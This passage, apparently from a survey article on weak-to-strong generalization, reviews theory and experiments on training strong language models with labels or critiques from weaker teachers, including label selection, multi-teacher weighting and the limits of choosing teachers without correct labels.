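A student that perfectly fit an unlimited number of weak labels would be a copy of its teacher. In practice, large students often improved at first and then got worse before they had seen every example once. Stopping training when they performed best would have raised the performance gap recovered (PGR) by about 5 points for reward models and 15 on the language tasks, but a developer needs correct labels to identify that point.

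Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, explain why the number of labels matters, using a model simple enough to solve. The correct answer is a weighted sum of the input's features. The teacher estimates the weights from noisy examples, so its weights $\beta_T$ are the true weights $\beta^*$ plus an error $e$. The student sees $m$ new inputs with the teacher's predictions. If $m$ is smaller than the number of features, many sets of weights fit these predictions exactly, and the student takes the smallest. That solution is

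$$\beta_S=P_m\,\beta_T=P_m\,\beta^*+P_m\,e$$

where $P_m$ keeps only the part of the weights that lies in directions covered by the student's $m$ inputs. The student therefore discards some of the truth and some of the teacher's error. It beats the teacher if it discards more error than truth.

This can happen when the truth is concentrated in the directions in which inputs vary most, while the teacher's error is spread thinly over all directions. Suppose there are 100 directions. The truth lies in the first 10, and each of these that the student misses adds 1 to its squared error. The teacher's noise adds 0.05 to the teacher's squared error in each direction, for a total of 5. Suppose also that $m$ inputs cover exactly the first $m$ directions, though real inputs do so only roughly.

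| Examples from the teacher | Error from missing truth | Error inherited from the teacher | Student's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.25 | 5.25 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 50 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The student is worse than its teacher with 5 examples, far better with 10, and identical to it with 100. In the full theory, the range of example counts for which the student beats its teacher depends on the noise and on how quickly the variation falls off from one direction to the next. This range sometimes splits in two, and sometimes includes every number below the number of features.

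Zeinalpour and Najafi assume linear models, squared error and random noise, and they train both models until they fit their data exactly. In the first version, the student can outperform the teacher despite being no more capable. In the second, the student has more features than the teacher, and either the number of examples or the number of features determines how much error passes to the student, depending on the conditions. When the number of features determines the error, more examples help instead of hurting.

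Neither version describes GPT-4, but Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which the student's advantage also disappeared as the teacher labelled more examples. Fresh examples from a stronger teacher bring the student closer to the truth, but the usual advice for distillation reverses when the teacher is weaker, because its examples can eventually lead the student away from the truth.

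### Deciding which labels to believe

If weak labels help on some questions and harm on others, a developer can try to use only the helpful ones. Lang and colleagues do this by training the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, the student trains on its own answer. Otherwise it trains on the teacher's label, after a small adjustment towards the labels of similar questions.

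In their experiments, GPT-2, a model from 2019, taught a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the PGR in brackets.

| How the student trained | SciQ (science) | BoolQ (reading) | CosmosQA (common sense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, the teacher | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| On all the weak labels | 77.9 (0.46) | 65.9 (0.04) | 72.0 (0.21) |
| With the confidence loss | 82.2 (0.61) | 62.2 (−0.11) | 73.4 (0.27) |
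| On selected labels | 83.3 (0.65) | 68.6 (0.15) | 75.1 (0.35) |
| On correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

Selection performed best on all three datasets, but its lead over the confidence loss was small except on BoolQ, where the confidence loss left the student worse than its teacher. Selection recovered only 15 per cent of the gap on BoolQ. With a better teacher, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model, it recovered 41 per cent on BoolQ and 71 per cent on SciQ. A version without the estimate of what the student knows still recovered 63 per cent on SciQ, compared with 45 per cent for ordinary training. Much of the improvement on SciQ therefore came from something other than that estimate.

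It is also uncertain what the classifier detects. Lang and colleagues print six science questions, each with a proposed answer for the student to accept or reject. The three with scores near 100 per cent all have the right answer, and the three with scores near 13 per cent all have a plausible wrong one, such as "acid snow" for acid rain. Six examples prove little, but a student that accepts plausible answers too readily would produce the same pattern.

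*Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) instead uses a small network to predict whether the teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal activations at the last token of that answer. The student then trains only on the labels that the network scores highest. For comparison, the researchers also trained the student on the same number of randomly chosen weak labels and on the same number of correct ones.

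| Teacher (its accuracy) and student | Student before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2 1B (43.1) and 13B, general knowledge | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (52.6) and 14B, general knowledge | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (4.3) and 4B, competition mathematics | 10.9 | 19.6 | 22.0 | 22.9 |

Trusted labels were nearly as good as correct ones. On general knowledge, the difference was statistically insignificant in five of eight teacher-student combinations, and in one the trusted labels did better. Selecting labels by the teacher's own confidence was less effective, giving 75.1 per cent for the largest OLMo2 student, compared with 80.9 for trusted labels. The teacher's activations evidently contain signs of a mistake that its stated probabilities don't show.

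The PGR can also be high when the teacher has contributed very little, because it measures recovery from the teacher's accuracy. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure recovery from the student's accuracy before training, and by that measure the random labels recovered 12 per cent for the largest OLMo2 student. The same result gives a PGR of 83 per cent, but the student would have had a PGR of 81 per cent without any training, because it was already far better than its teacher. A report of a high PGR should therefore include the student's score before training.

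Both methods bring back correct labels, though from other datasets. Lang and colleagues found that their classifier transferred from science questions to reading, common sense and mathematics. The trust function also transferred to new datasets with the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. It also favours easy examples, as abstaining teachers do, though Uzunoğlu and colleagues think this helps the student learn.

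### Which weak teacher to choose

In most of these experiments, the teacher labels the same kind of example it trained on, but a person supervising a superhuman system would often judge unfamiliar work. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, give the example of a radiologist who reads scans from an unfamiliar machine. They tested such a shift by training the weak teacher on ordinary photographs and having it label corrupted ones. On 11 of 19 kinds of corruption, the student ended up less accurate than its teacher.

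Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak teachers and lets the student learn how much weight to give each:

1. The student first trains only on examples for which all the teachers predict the same label.
2. It then trains on all the examples, with a weighted average of the teachers' predictions as its target.
3. Training alternates between adjusting the student and adjusting the weights, so that teachers whose predictions fit the student's developing view gain influence.

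The method includes the first stage because an untrained student might favour whichever teacher resembles it. Jeon and colleagues report improvements over the best alternative: 55 per cent for images, 57 per cent for text and 33 per cent for training on preferences. The student usually gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, even though it had no correct labels to identify that teacher. But in the first stage the student will learn any mistake that all the teachers share, and in many of the experiments the teachers differed only in their random starting points.

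The most accurate teacher may not even be the best choice. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, divide a teacher's squared error into a part $I$ that the student inherits and a part $F$ that it filters out because it can't represent it. If $A$ is the error that the student would make even with correct labels, then

$$\text{teacher's error}=I+F,\qquad \text{student's error}=A+I$$

The student has a smaller error than its teacher if $F$, the error it filters out, is greater than $A$, the error it adds. In one of the paper's examples, the teachers' average error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. This could happen if $A$ is 2 and the teacher's error has components of 1 and 4. If the student filters out the 4, its error is 1 + 2 = 3. If it filters out the 1, its error is 4 + 2 = 6, which is worse than its teacher's. A developer should therefore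 prefer a teacher with large errors that the student ignores to one with smaller errors that it copies.

When $A$ is zero, the student's advantage over its teacher and the disagreement between them both equal $F$. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, for another measure of error and again under assumptions, the student outperforms its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. Developers can measure disagreement without correct labels, but disagreement alone is not a reliable measure of progress. On BoolQ, the student trained with the confidence loss moved away from its teacher's labels and became less accurate than the teacher.

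Li and Cai show that a developer can't, in general, tell from unlabelled data whether training on a teacher's labels will improve the student. They construct two situations in which the inputs, the teachers' predictions and the resulting students are identical, and only the unknown correct answers differ. Training on the first teacher's labels increases the error from 3.25 to 4.25 in one situation and reduces it from 11.25 to 8.25 in the other. A developer needs some correct labels to tell the two apart. How many depends on the number of teachers being compared and how noisy the labels are, but not on the size of the student's representation.

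This seems to conflict with RAVEN, which finds a good teacher without correct labels. Jeon and colleagues report that more accurate teachers generally produced better students, so accuracy was a fair guide to choosing a teacher in their experiments. Li and Cai show that this guide can fail, but how often it does so in practice is unknown. Their proofs cover students whose predictions depend linearly on the labels, not ordinary fine-tuning of a language model, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

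### A critic that can't solve the problem

All these methods rely on the weak teacher's answers, but answering is what it does worst. A teacher that can't multiply 17 by 24 may still flag that the student's second product looks too small. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses the weak model only to suggest a direction for revision, such as a missing condition or a case to check. The strong model answers, the weak model criticises the answer, and the strong model writes a new one.

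With critiques from the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-4-mini, the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 improved from 61.6 to 72.1 per cent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but only from 50.5 to 52.0 per cent on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. On 60 competition mathematics problems, a Qwen3 model improved by two problems, from 71.7 to 75.0 per cent, with critiques from a smaller model that could solve only 40.0 per cent.

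Jin and colleagues also tested the effect of misleading critiques. They chose a critique that had changed an answer from wrong to right, or from right to wrong, and attached it to all the strong model's first answers to the same question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which at least one of 4 or 16 final answers was correct.

| What the strong model received | GPQA, 4 answers | GPQA, 16 answers | IFEval, 4 answers | IFEval, 16 answers |
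|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, and no revision | 74.8 | 83.8 | 72.3 | 77.8 |
| A critique of each answer | 77.3 | 90.4 | 84.6 | 90.8 |
| One helpful critique, reused | 80.3 | 92.4 | 86.0 | 90.9 |
| One misleading critique, reused | 68.2 | 83.3 | 81.6 | 88.0 |

On the science questions, the method depends on critiques that don't mislead. With four answers, the strong model scored more than six points lower with a misleading critique than with none. On IFEval, however, even the misleading critique produced a gain of about ten points. This suggests that much of the benefit there comes from revising at all, as Cupiał and colleagues found when they just told students to try again. Jin and colleagues don't include that control, and their unaided model writes half as many answers as the revising model.

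They then trained the strong model to work without the critic, using on-policy self-distillation with the critique in the teacher's prompt. Before training, a filter keeps a critique only if the revised answer is correct and the critique meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. This step therefore needs correct answers to select which of the weak model's critiques the student learns from. Without correct answers, a developer would have to recognise misleading critiques by reading them, which may be as hard as judging the answer.

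On IFEval, training raised the strong model's unaided accuracy from 61.6 to 68.7 per cent. In the science experiment, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model rose from 38.2 to 42.7 per cent on 121 questions after the sixth round of training, then fell back to 39.3 by the tenth. Choosing the best round again requires correct labels. Jin and colleagues compare the trained model only with its own starting point, so they don't show whether training on weak critiques works better than training on weak labels. But their results show that a weak model's critiques can contain useful information about problems it usually fails to solve.

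### Stronger, informed and weaker teachers compared

| | Stronger teacher | Informed teacher | Weaker teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is right when they disagree? | Usually the teacher, though less reliably on the tasks the student fails | The teacher about the final answer, if its information is correct, but not always about where the student went wrong | Often the student |
| What does training transfer? | Abilities and style, and sometimes errors and hidden traits | The content of the solution, or the skill of using feedback, and often an ability the student already had | A description of the task, or a direction for revision, which brings out the student's own ability |
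| What limits the student? | The teacher's accuracy, and how much of its knowledge the student can absorb | Whether the student can work out alone what the teacher was given | What the student already knows, and how easily it can copy the teacher's mistakes |
| How does failure show? | The student moves closer to the teacher but further from the truth, or confidently states things it doesn't know | Assisted accuracy rises while unassisted accuracy stands still, or the student stops checking its work | The student repeats the teacher's mistakes, and its accuracy peaks and then falls back, which only correct labels reveal |
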